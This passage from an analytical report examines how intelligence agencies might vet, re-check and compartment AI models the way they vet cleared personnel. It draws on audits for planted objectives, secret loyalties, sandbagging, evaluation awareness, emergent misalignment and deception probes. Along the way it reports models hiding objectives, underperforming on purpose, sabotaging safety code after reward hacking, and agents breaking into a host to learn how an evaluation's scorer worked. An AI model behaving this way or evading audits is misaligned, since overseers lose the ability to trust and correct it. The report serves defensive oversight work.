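| K. Handling protected information | Leaks and careless handling | Leakage tests with marked material | Working |
| L. Outside activities | Work that conflicts with security duties | The supplier's other customers and obligations | Remote |
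| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorised entry or misuse of systems | Tests of whether the model stays within its permissions | Working |

Guideline K probably transfers best to models because it covers negligent as well as deliberate disclosure, so an adjudicator can apply it without deciding whether a model intended the disclosure. A tester can place marked facts in a restricted document, give the model an unrelated task for a reader without access to that document, and search the output for those facts. The test is easy to repeat, and its results are easy to interpret, at least when the model copies a fact rather than just letting it influence a conclusion.

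Allegiance is harder to assess. The directive says of people, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." An auditor can likewise find evidence of a hidden loyalty in a model, but finding none does not prove that the model is loyal.

Little of Guideline F carries over from people to AI models. It assumes that a person short of money may do something wrong to get it. A model has no debts, but an outsider may still be able to manipulate it, for example by hiding instructions in a document that it has to summarise. Investigators can find a person's debts in records, but a tester can measure a model's susceptibility only by attempting the manipulation. A person who resists a bribe also has some reason to report it, while a model that ignores a hidden instruction may leave no trace that anyone tried.

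Mitigation also works differently for a model. Many of the directive's mitigating conditions depend on time having passed since the conduct, but fixed weights don't change over time. Retraining might count as rehabilitation, but it produces a new set of weights, which needs its own file. However, a tester can put the model back in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it repeats the act, whereas an adjudicator has to guess whether a person will.

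Rows on the form that have no counterpart in a model, such as alcohol use, should not count in its favour. A model cannot fail them, so marking those three rows clean would make the file seem to hold more evidence than it does. An agency would do better to delete them and add rows for defects that are rare in people, such as inventing a source.

### Who compiles the file

Most of what an agency can read about a new model comes from the developer's system card, which is similar to a model card but longer and describes the tests the developer ran before release. Like an applicant's statement on a security questionnaire, it comes from the party that knows the subject best and wants approval.

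When vetting people, investigators check an applicant's statement against records and other witnesses. A deliberate falsehood in it is a ground for refusing clearance, and so, under Guideline E, is refusing to cooperate with the investigation. An agency could apply the same rule to suppliers and treat a refusal to show weights or training data to a cleared auditor as non-cooperation. These are developers' most valuable secrets, and developers would object that giving copies to more people makes them easier to steal. Having auditors work on the developer's premises would meet much of that objection.

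Outside testing has its own weakness because the auditor usually arrives after training is over. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of defences against tampering with AI systems, recommends that developers run automated tests at every checkpoint, a saved stage of the model during training. Only the developer can do this, but a developer can also retrain a model until it passes a particular test, which then measures much less. The best file would combine the developer's training records with results from tests the developer has never seen.

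An auditor's access to the model matters as much as the auditor's independence. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the model text and read its replies. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal activity. *AI Integrity* judges black-box tests insufficient for national security because they are unlikely to uncover a backdoor, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. It recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data. It acknowledges that both are expensive for the largest models and that an adversary could design a backdoor to evade them.

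Outside evaluation has also come up in Congress. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". It also cites an October Reuters report on a dispute over how much of such reviews should be public. That dispute matters less to an agency handling secrets, which needs the auditors' findings whether or not they are published.

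### Audits that search for planted objectives

Researchers measure how well audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned would score well with the automated grader used in its training, and to conceal this when asked. Asking the model directly was useless, but three of four teams found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the others also had its weights and training data.

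Three out of four is encouraging, but the result covers only one model and four teams. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game about sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on tests that could lead an agency to underestimate the model it is admitting. In an initial trial round, auditors had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The team that built the models made only a token effort to hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in the study as a whole, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

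*AuditBench* is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours once with each of four training methods. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what an intelligence agency would fear. They used an AI agent instead of human auditors, built it on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

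The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue, which tended to expose what the target had learned in training. Success varied widely between target models, however. On models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, it averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A careful adversary would presumably choose the training methods that are hardest to audit, so 22.2% is the better guide to the chance of finding a planted loyalty.

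White-box tools helped on the easiest models and slightly hurt on those trained more strongly against confessing. This seems to conflict with *AI Integrity*, partly because the two works address different problems. A black-box auditor can see several AuditBench behaviours, such as flattery, in ordinary conversation. But a backdoor may never appear in conversation, leaving evidence only inside the model or in its training data. The AI investigator also used its tools badly, sometimes continuing to ask generic questions after receiving a clear clue. A skilled person with the same tools might do better, as might a stronger model.

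The benchmark has a more serious limit for an adjudicator: all 56 models had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often the same auditor would accuse a sound model. An agency deciding whether to approve a model needs both rates.

Most detection methods also require evaluators to know in advance which kind of unusual behaviour to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reviews work on several kinds and finds this limitation, along with a usual need for labelled examples. The one notable exception it names recovers poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, so it only catches backdoors planted through such data.

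### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a model's tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal, while appearing to work normally for everyone else. It is the closest AI equivalent of a recruited agent, though a model can have one without knowing or wanting anything.

Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow version of this. They trained three sizes of the Qwen model to favour one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The training data included many near misses, such as the same conversation about a different politician, in which the model was supposed to refuse. After training, the behaviour appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations about the wrong politician and at most 1 in 40 that lacked the right conditions.

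They then gave auditors different amounts of information. Five fixed black-box methods found nothing in any model when the auditors knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and still found nothing when the auditors knew the condition that triggered the behaviour. Once the auditors knew the principal, the best result was 17% (5 of 30 answers), from direct questioning. For models trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples, the best was about 3%.

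When an automated auditor knew both the principal and the trigger, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had tampered with it, so an auditor needs an untouched version of the model for comparison. The audit therefore still depends on provenance.

An intelligence agency has one advantage over an ordinary auditor, because it already keeps a list of likely principals. Testing 20 foreign services against 50 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 automated conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider exhaustive searches of this sort prohibitively expensive, but a government could probably afford one of this size for a model that thousands of officers will use. The search would still miss any loyalty whose trigger was not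 among the 50 tested.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at about 3% it was 1 of 3. These counts are small, and 100 random conversations from the 3% set would include only about three poisoned ones, so the model may have missed two of them. Still, one hit is enough to start an inquiry. The planted material was also conspicuous because it encouraged political violence. A thousand documents with a slightly generous view of one country's claim to an island would not stand out in the same way, and Lamerton and Roger cite work suggesting that attackers can craft data to pass such monitoring.

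Training data is also the part of the file an agency is least likely to have. If the supplier will not disclose it, an honest adjudicator would record the gap as what the directive calls a deviation, and would have to explain why the agency was accepting it.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a model commits a bad act, such as leaking a marked fact, with the same probability *p* on every task. The chance of seeing no bad act in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

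If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, an agency can claim that its failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300. The same arithmetic applies to the zeros in Lamerton and Roger's results. Each came from 30 answers, so the true detection rate behind any one of them could be as high as about 10%.

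Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the volume of work. An officer might write a few hundred reports a year. If copies of one model handle a million tasks in that time, a rate just under the bound would still mean about 100 bad acts.

The bound also depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet:

- The tests must be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of one scenario may tell an agency little more than the first few hundred did.
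- The grader must notice the bad act. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles.
- The tests must resemble the real work, including its rare cases. If a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, a random set of 30,000 has only about a 26% chance of containing it even once.

The last condition is the most troublesome when testing for a planted loyalty. The loyalty could affect far fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks overall, yet appear every time the one subject that mattered came up. An agency should therefore devote a good part of its tests to subjects where such a loyalty would matter and calculate a separate bound for those subjects.

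### When a model can tell that it is under test

The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine in ten of the tests and would behave well in those regardless, only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean results are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of misconduct in work it does not recognise as a test rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. AI researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. People also know when they are being tested, as Montes did in her polygraph, but a person under investigation has to keep up the deception in ordinary life between interviews.

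In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests, and an adjudicator could not tell how much from the 0.4% figure alone.

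In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that recent models can study the test itself, which is a problem for anyone who relies on test scores, although the agents in this case were not trying to look harmless.

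Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one, because it may do so without writing it down. A better method is for testers to give the model the same task in two forms, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like casual use, and to treat a difference in behaviour as a warning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* lists this among the methods for detecting sandbagging, along with adding random noise to the model's internals, which can bring out an ability the model was suppressing. The paper also notes that reading the model's written reasoning does not reliably expose covert sandbagging.

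Agencies could also use their years of genuine reporting to make tests harder to recognise. They could run a candidate model on live tasks inside the real system for some months, keep its output away from readers, and have analysts review what it wrote and omitted. Pistillo and colleagues ask for adversarial tests under the conditions of intended use, and this trial would be a realistic version. The trial would need restrictions, because the model would be reading real secrets before anyone had cleared it. It would also be slow, and 30,000 careful reviews would occupy a large staff. Repeating tests after deployment can extend the sample, but by then the agency has already taken the risk.

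### Refusal, approval and conditions

The clearest recent refusal came from a developer. At the end of September, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. For a person, such behaviour would fall under Guideline M, which covers unauthorised entry into computer systems and the use of one system to reach another.

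OpenAI resolved the doubt against the model, as the directive would require, at some commercial cost. But the company was investigator, adjudicator and employer at once. If it had read the same results more generously, an outside customer might never have learned there was a doubt. The decision was also about public release, and a supplier could still offer a government customer a model it had withheld from everyone else. An agency offered such a model should ask for the test results that led to the decision to withhold it before reading anything else in the file.

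Refusing a model should be easier than refusing a person, because it ends nobody's career and the developer can retrain the model and resubmit it a month later. The pressure to approve comes from officials who want the capability and fear that a rival service already has it. The DIA admitted Montes early because it was short of analysts, and officials could use a shortage of AI analysts to justify admitting a model early.

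On present evidence, few models could qualify for the equivalent of a full clearance. The audits miss too many planted behaviours, and a clean test record means little for a model that can recognise tests. Conditional approval fits the evidence better. An agency might give one configuration of a model access to one body of reporting until a fixed date, with no ability to send anything out.

Under the directive, no amount of oversight can replace "the self-discipline and integrity of an individual" who holds secrets, so a finding of trustworthiness has to come before access. AI control protocols do not rest on such a finding, so they have no counterpart to adjudication. An agency that relies on one still needs the file, since evidence of what a model can do and where it has failed helps to decide how tight the limits should be.

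## Re-checking a model after it has access

An agency that sets an end date on a model's approval is still exposed to problems that arise before then. US agencies faced the same risk with people for decades. According to The Hill, officials checked the criminal and credit records of secret-clearance holders every ten years and those of top-secret holders every five. The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which software checks the records all the time.

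### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The old system was slow and expensive, and it missed things. In *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) counted about 156,000 unfinished reinvestigations in 2016, on top of some 416,000 unfinished investigations for secret and top-secret clearances. To ease the backlog, the Pentagon in 2017 lengthened the interval between top-secret reinvestigations from five years to six, which left more time for problems to develop unnoticed. A top-secret investigation cost about $5,600 in 2018, while companies offered to monitor a person's records for 20 cents to $5 a month.

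In 2014 the Justice Department found that USIS, a contractor that had vetted the leaker Edward Snowden, had filed at least 665,000 flawed background checks in four and a half years, about 40% of its submissions.

Pilot projects suggested that automated checks would find cases the old system missed. In 2012 the Army ran them on 4,000 cleared people chosen at random. It revoked 35 clearances, made 18 others conditional, and found 24 people with more than $25,000 in unreported unpaid debts. In a pilot with defence contractors the same year, the automated checks found 35 cases that the traditional investigation missed, but missed 23 that the investigation found.

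Luckey and colleagues therefore expected continuous evaluation to supplement reinvestigation, and they warned that most pilot results were not public. But at the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council runs Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of government vetting that began in 2018. A presidential order still requires reinvestigation, but enrolment in continuous vetting now counts as compliance, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a jobs site. If the 2012 comparison is any guide, some cases that a full investigation would have found will now go unnoticed unless something else triggers an alert.

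DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes software that checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases, public records, credit and foreign travel, and produces an alert when a new entry appears. DCSA staff check whether the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue, and investigators gather the facts. Adjudicators then uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance (DCSA, 2022), so a person makes the decision even though software starts the process. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports an example from the agency in which an alert showed that an employee was wanted for attempted murder, five and a half years before the next scheduled check.

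In Britain, continuous evaluation is "largely aspirational", according to Paul Martin's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (RUSI, 2025). He writes that an ordinary security clearance needs a formal review only after ten years, and the highest level after seven.

### The US programme in 2026

*Federal Workforce* (2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports the council's statement that agencies have enrolled all national security personnel in continuous vetting. By mid-2026, 78% of the whole federal workforce that the reform is meant to cover was enrolled. The council nonetheless rates its own progress on managing risk "Poor", because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

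The number of alerts has grown faster than the means of dealing with them. In *Personnel Vetting*, her February testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the GAO, Czyz (2026) reported that the number of alerts needing review each quarter had more than tripled in about two years, from roughly 30,000 in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 by the spring of 2025. The computer system that should help process them, which the Pentagon began developing in 2016, was due in 2019 and is now planned for the end of fiscal year 2027. The Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on this and older systems by 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The GAO found the new cost estimate reliable but the schedule still unreliable, and a third of the agencies it surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. The end date for the whole reform has slipped by two years, to the end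 of fiscal year 2028.

The backlog has started to move from reinvestigations to alerts. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, the number of alert cases waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter. That is several times the GAO's count, so the two figures presumably measure different things. The department classed 92% of its alerts as low-risk and 2%, or about 10,000, as high-risk. An executive at the contractor MANTECH complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions.

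RAND's forecast of large savings did not include the cost of in-depth reviews of the people the system flagged. An agency that sets up alerts for AI models could easily make the same mistake.

### Life events and configuration changes

Continuous vetting looks for life events because people change without their employer doing anything. An analyst who was solvent at the last check may now owe a year's salary, and bank records showing the debt are indirect evidence of a possible new motive. The method catches only what leaves a record. Martin points out that an absence of adverse records does not prove good behaviour, and record checks would probably have found little on Montes.

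If an agency gives a model with fixed weights the same input in the same configuration next year, the possible answers and their probabilities will be the same as today. But what people do to the model and what it reads can change. Martin and Mercer describe several ways a sound AI system can go wrong after deployment. New data may alter its behaviour, an attacker may slip instructions into its input, or well-meaning developers may modify its standing instructions a little at a time. They call this last process "prompt-rot". They also warn that an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original system did.

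Most of these changes happen on computers that the agency or its supplier controls, so an agency can detect them far more reliably than it can learn about an employee's debts. Before each start, a program can compare hashes of the model's weights, instructions and tool list with the approved record, and block the model if anything differs. If the supplier runs the model on its own machines, the agency cannot do this check itself. It needs a signed statement from the supplier identifying the exact weights in use, and a contract that requires the supplier to announce any change beforehand.

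A clearance can also go out of date even if the model's configuration stays the same. Graves wants agencies to re-check models against the current threat, the mission and any new kinds of failure that AI developers discover. If a war breaks out, for example, omissions by a model approved for summarising trade reports may matter much more. News that a related model has a hidden flaw should prompt a re-check, as an arrest record does for a person. Fixed review dates still help catch slow changes of this sort, which produce no alert.

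### Changes that should void a clearance

A change to the weights should void the whole clearance, including the audit of the weights. Other changes should void only the approval of that configuration, and the agency can then repeat the shorter set of tests. No US directive contains a list of these changes, so the one below is a proposal.

| Change | Why the old approval no longer holds | What to repeat |
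|---|---|---|
| New weights, even under the same product name | The agency audited a different file | Everything |
| Further training of any size, by anyone | Training on one narrow task can change conduct elsewhere | Everything |
| Compression of the weights to save memory | The compressed model may answer differently from the one tested | Comparison with the original, then the shorter tests |
| Edited instructions | Small edits add up, and none looks important alone | Shorter tests |
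| A new tool or wider permissions | The same mistake can do more harm | Tests that include the tool |
| A new body of reporting | New subjects may trigger conduct that earlier tests never reached | Tests on those subjects and a new decision on access |
| Memory beyond an agreed size or age | Old material, including planted instructions, can affect later work | A reset, or the shorter tests |
| Removal of a safeguard | The approval depended on it | Review of the conditions |

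Re-testing after every edit could make the system unusable, because a team improving an AI analyst may edit its instructions every day. The agency could instead collect the edits, release them weekly and run the shorter tests automatically before each release. It should not exempt minor edits, because prompt-rot consists of minor edits.

If a supplier retrains a model to fix a dangerous flaw, a strict rule against using unaudited versions would keep the flawed version in service until the audit of the new one is complete. Taking both versions out of service is safest. If the agency cannot do without the model, it could run the repaired version under tighter limits during the audit, much as an adjudicator can grant a person conditional access.

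### Why a small amount of training matters

The main evidence for voiding a clearance after any further training, even training on only one task, comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to a request for code with code that had a security flaw, and did not mention the flaw. They then asked the trained model open questions unrelated to programming and used another model to grade the answers.

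On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending harmful acts to users or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, which shows how much the result of a re-test depends on the choice of questions.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough, and the apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present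 and almost none when it was absent, so it would have passed a re-test without the trigger.

Later work has repeated the result with other data and other models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reproduced the effect and found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it. So the damage may be easy to repair, at least when somebody has noticed it.

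Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes the case closest to a developer's ordinary work. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project 12% of the time. Standard safety training then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks that used software tools, so an agency that re-tested it only by asking questions would have approved it.

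All these experiments involved training on bad conduct or rewarding it, so they do not show that training a model on, say, Arabic place names would corrupt it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that even harmless training data weakened models' refusals of dangerous requests, though less than harmful data did. Intelligence agencies also have some unusual training data, such as cover stories, which would teach a model to deceive people. The security-class experiment suggests that stating a legitimate purpose in the examples may help, but nobody has published a test of this on intelligence work.

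A re-test has to cover behavior the team did not intend to change. If a team has trained a model to translate better, for example, it has to check the model's honesty, handling of secrets and use of tools as well as its translations, even if the translations are excellent.

### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose an agency approved a model on the understanding that it does a certain bad act in at most 0.1% of tasks, and now wants to know whether the rate has risen to 0.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one bad act in *n* independent trials is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. This reaches 95% when *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), which rounds up to 598 trials.

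If an agency ran 598 trials and treated a single bad act as proof that the model had changed, it would often raise false alarms. Even if the model still acted badly only at the tolerated rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad act in 598 trials would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁹⁸, or about 45%.

Requiring more bad acts before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Only more trials improve both:

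| Trials | Bad acts needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 0.1% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is now 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 598 | 2 | 12% | 80% |
| 598 | 3 | 2% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 5% | 97% |

Even the last rule would produce too many false alarms if the agency used it too often. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, weekly re-testing would produce two or three a year for each unchanged model. The agency can detect most changes by comparing hashes, so it has little reason to run the full set of trials every week and can save it for real changes and fixed review dates.

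A single bad act should still be investigated, whatever the statistics. If a model leaks a fact from a compartment during a test, for example, someone should find out how. The calculation is only for judging whether the leak is evidence that the model is worse than before.

Agencies can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself, which they cannot do with a person. If an agency has kept a copy of the approved configuration, it can give the old and new versions the same 2,000 tasks. If the old version commits two bad acts and the new one commits ten, that would suggest the change caused the increase, because the tasks were the same. If the hashes match but the counts still differ widely, the cause may be chance or something missing from the record, such as the software that runs the model.

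### The polygraph and the false-alarm problem

Agencies have long wanted to check more than what a person says and does, and the polygraph is their main attempt. It records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that these differ when a person lies. Montes passed one while spying for Cuba, and Graves notes that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means.

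Individual failures prove little about a test's accuracy. The US National Research Council reviewed the research in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) and found that polygraph tests about a specific incident were much better than chance but far from perfect, and that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. Its best-known example uses 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is generous for screening. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

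Suppose 10 of the 10,000 people tested are spies. If examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and only 8 of them are spies. If they set it to protect the innocent, just 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. This happens mostly because spies are so rare. With 9,990 innocent people, even a small error rate among them produces more false accusations than there are spies.

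### Reading a model's internal activity

The nearest counterpart for a model is to examine the numbers inside it while it works. A deception probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score for how likely an answer is to be deceptive. Researchers fit the formula to examples of honest and dishonest text. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Meta's Llama 3.3 model, with tests that included concealing an insider trade. The probes scored from 0.96 to 0.999 on the same kind of accuracy index that the National Research Council used. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

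The table below applies those figures to 10,000 answers, 10 of them deceptive, and shows the results beside the polygraph example. The probe's row assumes that the probe would perform as well in deployment as in the laboratory.

| Check | Guilty cases flagged, of 10 | Innocent cases flagged, of 9,990 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
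| Polygraph set to protect the innocent | 2 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |
| Deception probe | 9 or 10 | About 100 | About 1 in 11 |

The probe does much better, but most of its alarms are still false. Across a million tasks a year, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. A failed polygraph can stall someone's career for months, but an agency can resolve one of these alarms more easily by rerunning the flagged task a hundred times and comparing the answers with the source documents.

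However, the laboratory figures are unlikely to hold in an intelligence agency. The researchers measured the 1% false-alarm rate on conversations unrelated to deception, whereas intelligence reporting is full of double agents, forged documents and cover stories. A probe that responds partly to the subject of deception could repeatedly flag honest summaries. The researchers concluded that current probes were not good enough to be a robust defence. Further training also changes a model's internal activity, so the agency would have to test the probe again after such training, which is when it would most want to use it.

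Anthropic's 2026 method, natural language autoencoders, describes a model's internal activity in plain language instead of giving a score. According to Graves, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. Detecting this recognition may be the method's most useful application in a re-check, because it helps an agency judge how far to trust a clean test result.

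Graves gives no error rate for the method, so an adjudicator cannot do the calculation in the table above. A translation can also be fluent but wrong, and an investigator would find it hard to disregard a sentence such as "I must avoid detection" even if it were wrong. For now, an agency should use these translations to decide what to investigate and should not clear or reject a model on them alone, a rule that would also have improved the use of polygraphs.

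Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a supplier may refuse. Like any other test, they also lose value if a developer retrains a model until it passes them, so the agency should ask whether anyone has done so.

### Repeatable tests and leaked tests

A re-check of a model can be more thorough than any reinvestigation of a person. A person asked the same question 2,000 times would soon work out what the investigator wanted to know. An agency can repeat an identical test on a model as often as it likes. Language models don't tire (Martin and Mercer call them "endlessly patient"), and a model won't remember earlier attempts if the agency clears its memory each time.

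An agency re-checking an employee can use records that courts, banks and police forces keep for their own purposes and that the employee has little control over. A model has no life outside its work, so most of the evidence about it comes from tests by the agency or the supplier. If those tests are bad, there is little independent evidence to reveal it. Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because a model that recognises a re-test may behave differently during it than in its daily work.

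Tests can also leak. Developers train new models on text from the internet, which may include published tests, the expected answers and discussion of how earlier models failed. A later model can then score well because it has learned the test. Montes did the human equivalent when she obtained her own security file and passed the investigators' reports to Cuba, but a published test can reach every developer at once without anybody intending it.

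An agency should therefore write its own tests and keep them classified. Running them on a supplier's machines exposes them to the supplier, so the agency should use its own network where it can. Where it can't, it should forbid the supplier to store the tests or train on them. Reusing the same test makes model versions easiest to compare, but also makes the test most likely to leak. One compromise is to keep a fixed set for comparing versions and write a fresh set for each re-check. If a new version improves on the fixed set but not on the fresh one, the agency should suspect that the fixed set has leaked and replace it.

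## Limiting what each AI analyst can know

An agency can vet and re-check a model carefully and still approve one that leaks, so it also has to limit how much any one AI analyst could leak. Agencies limit this for people through need-to-know. The rule suits models well in one respect, because an agency can erase everything a model holds except what it learned in training, but it cannot erase an officer's memory.

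### Into a compartment and out again

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, lets a person see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. Need-to-know is an official determination that the person "requires access to specific classified information" for a lawful government task, so finding a report useful is not enough. The order defines access broadly, as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information", which is awkward to apply when an AI model is involved.

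Compartments add further steps. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5105.21-V3* (2012), a manual that the department amended in 2020, requires roughly the following:

1. A security officer interviews the candidate.
2. A senior intelligence official confirms that the candidate needs the material for an assigned task. Rank or job title alone is never enough.
3. Adjudicators find the candidate eligible.
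4. The candidate signs a nondisclosure statement that binds for life.
5. A security officer briefs the candidate on what the compartment protects and how to handle it, then records the admission in a central database.

If the person changes jobs or otherwise no longer needs the material, officials must cancel the access and debrief the person. A separate policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance Number 704.3* (2008), covers people who lose access against their will and includes an appeals process.

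People still remember what they learned after a debriefing, so the agency relies on the signed statement, which it must keep for at least 70 years or until the person dies. A model's signature would give the agency no assurance, so the agency has to control what information the model holds.

### Jack Teixeira and the unenforced rule

Jack Teixeira was a junior computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a top-secret clearance and an account on JWICS, a top-secret intelligence network, because he helped maintain it. From about February 2022 he posted classified information to a chat group on Discord, first as rewritten text and later as photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

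The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) explains how Jack Teixeira could read so much. Technicians needed access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. But many people in the unit believed that a clearance and an account entitled them to read anything they could find. The unit made this worse by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered.

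His colleagues did notice. In the summer of 2022 someone saw him reading intelligence. In September a colleague saw him copying some of it onto a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked whether he had. In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some himself with information he should not have had. By then he had been ordered twice to stop, but in January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again. Three people knew they had to report this to security officials but deliberately withheld the full account. Nobody monitored the printers, so he could print whatever he liked on night shifts.

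According to Defense One (2023), the Air Force disciplined 15 people and declared that clearance levels and need-to-know were "two fundamentally distinct concepts". The Department of the Air Force Inspector General also identified a deeper problem with most guidance, which treats need-to-know as a decision by the person who hands over the information. On a network, readers retrieve information themselves without anyone handing it over.

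An AI analyst that can search a whole network but is told to read only what its task requires is in much the same position as Teixeira. Like his supervisors' orders, the instruction leaves the model able to retrieve any document on the network. If the database blocks requests for anything outside the task, the limit no longer depends on the model following instructions. Such a barrier would have stopped Teixeira, but not Ana Montes, who searched only within her own remit.

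### The four places where a model holds information

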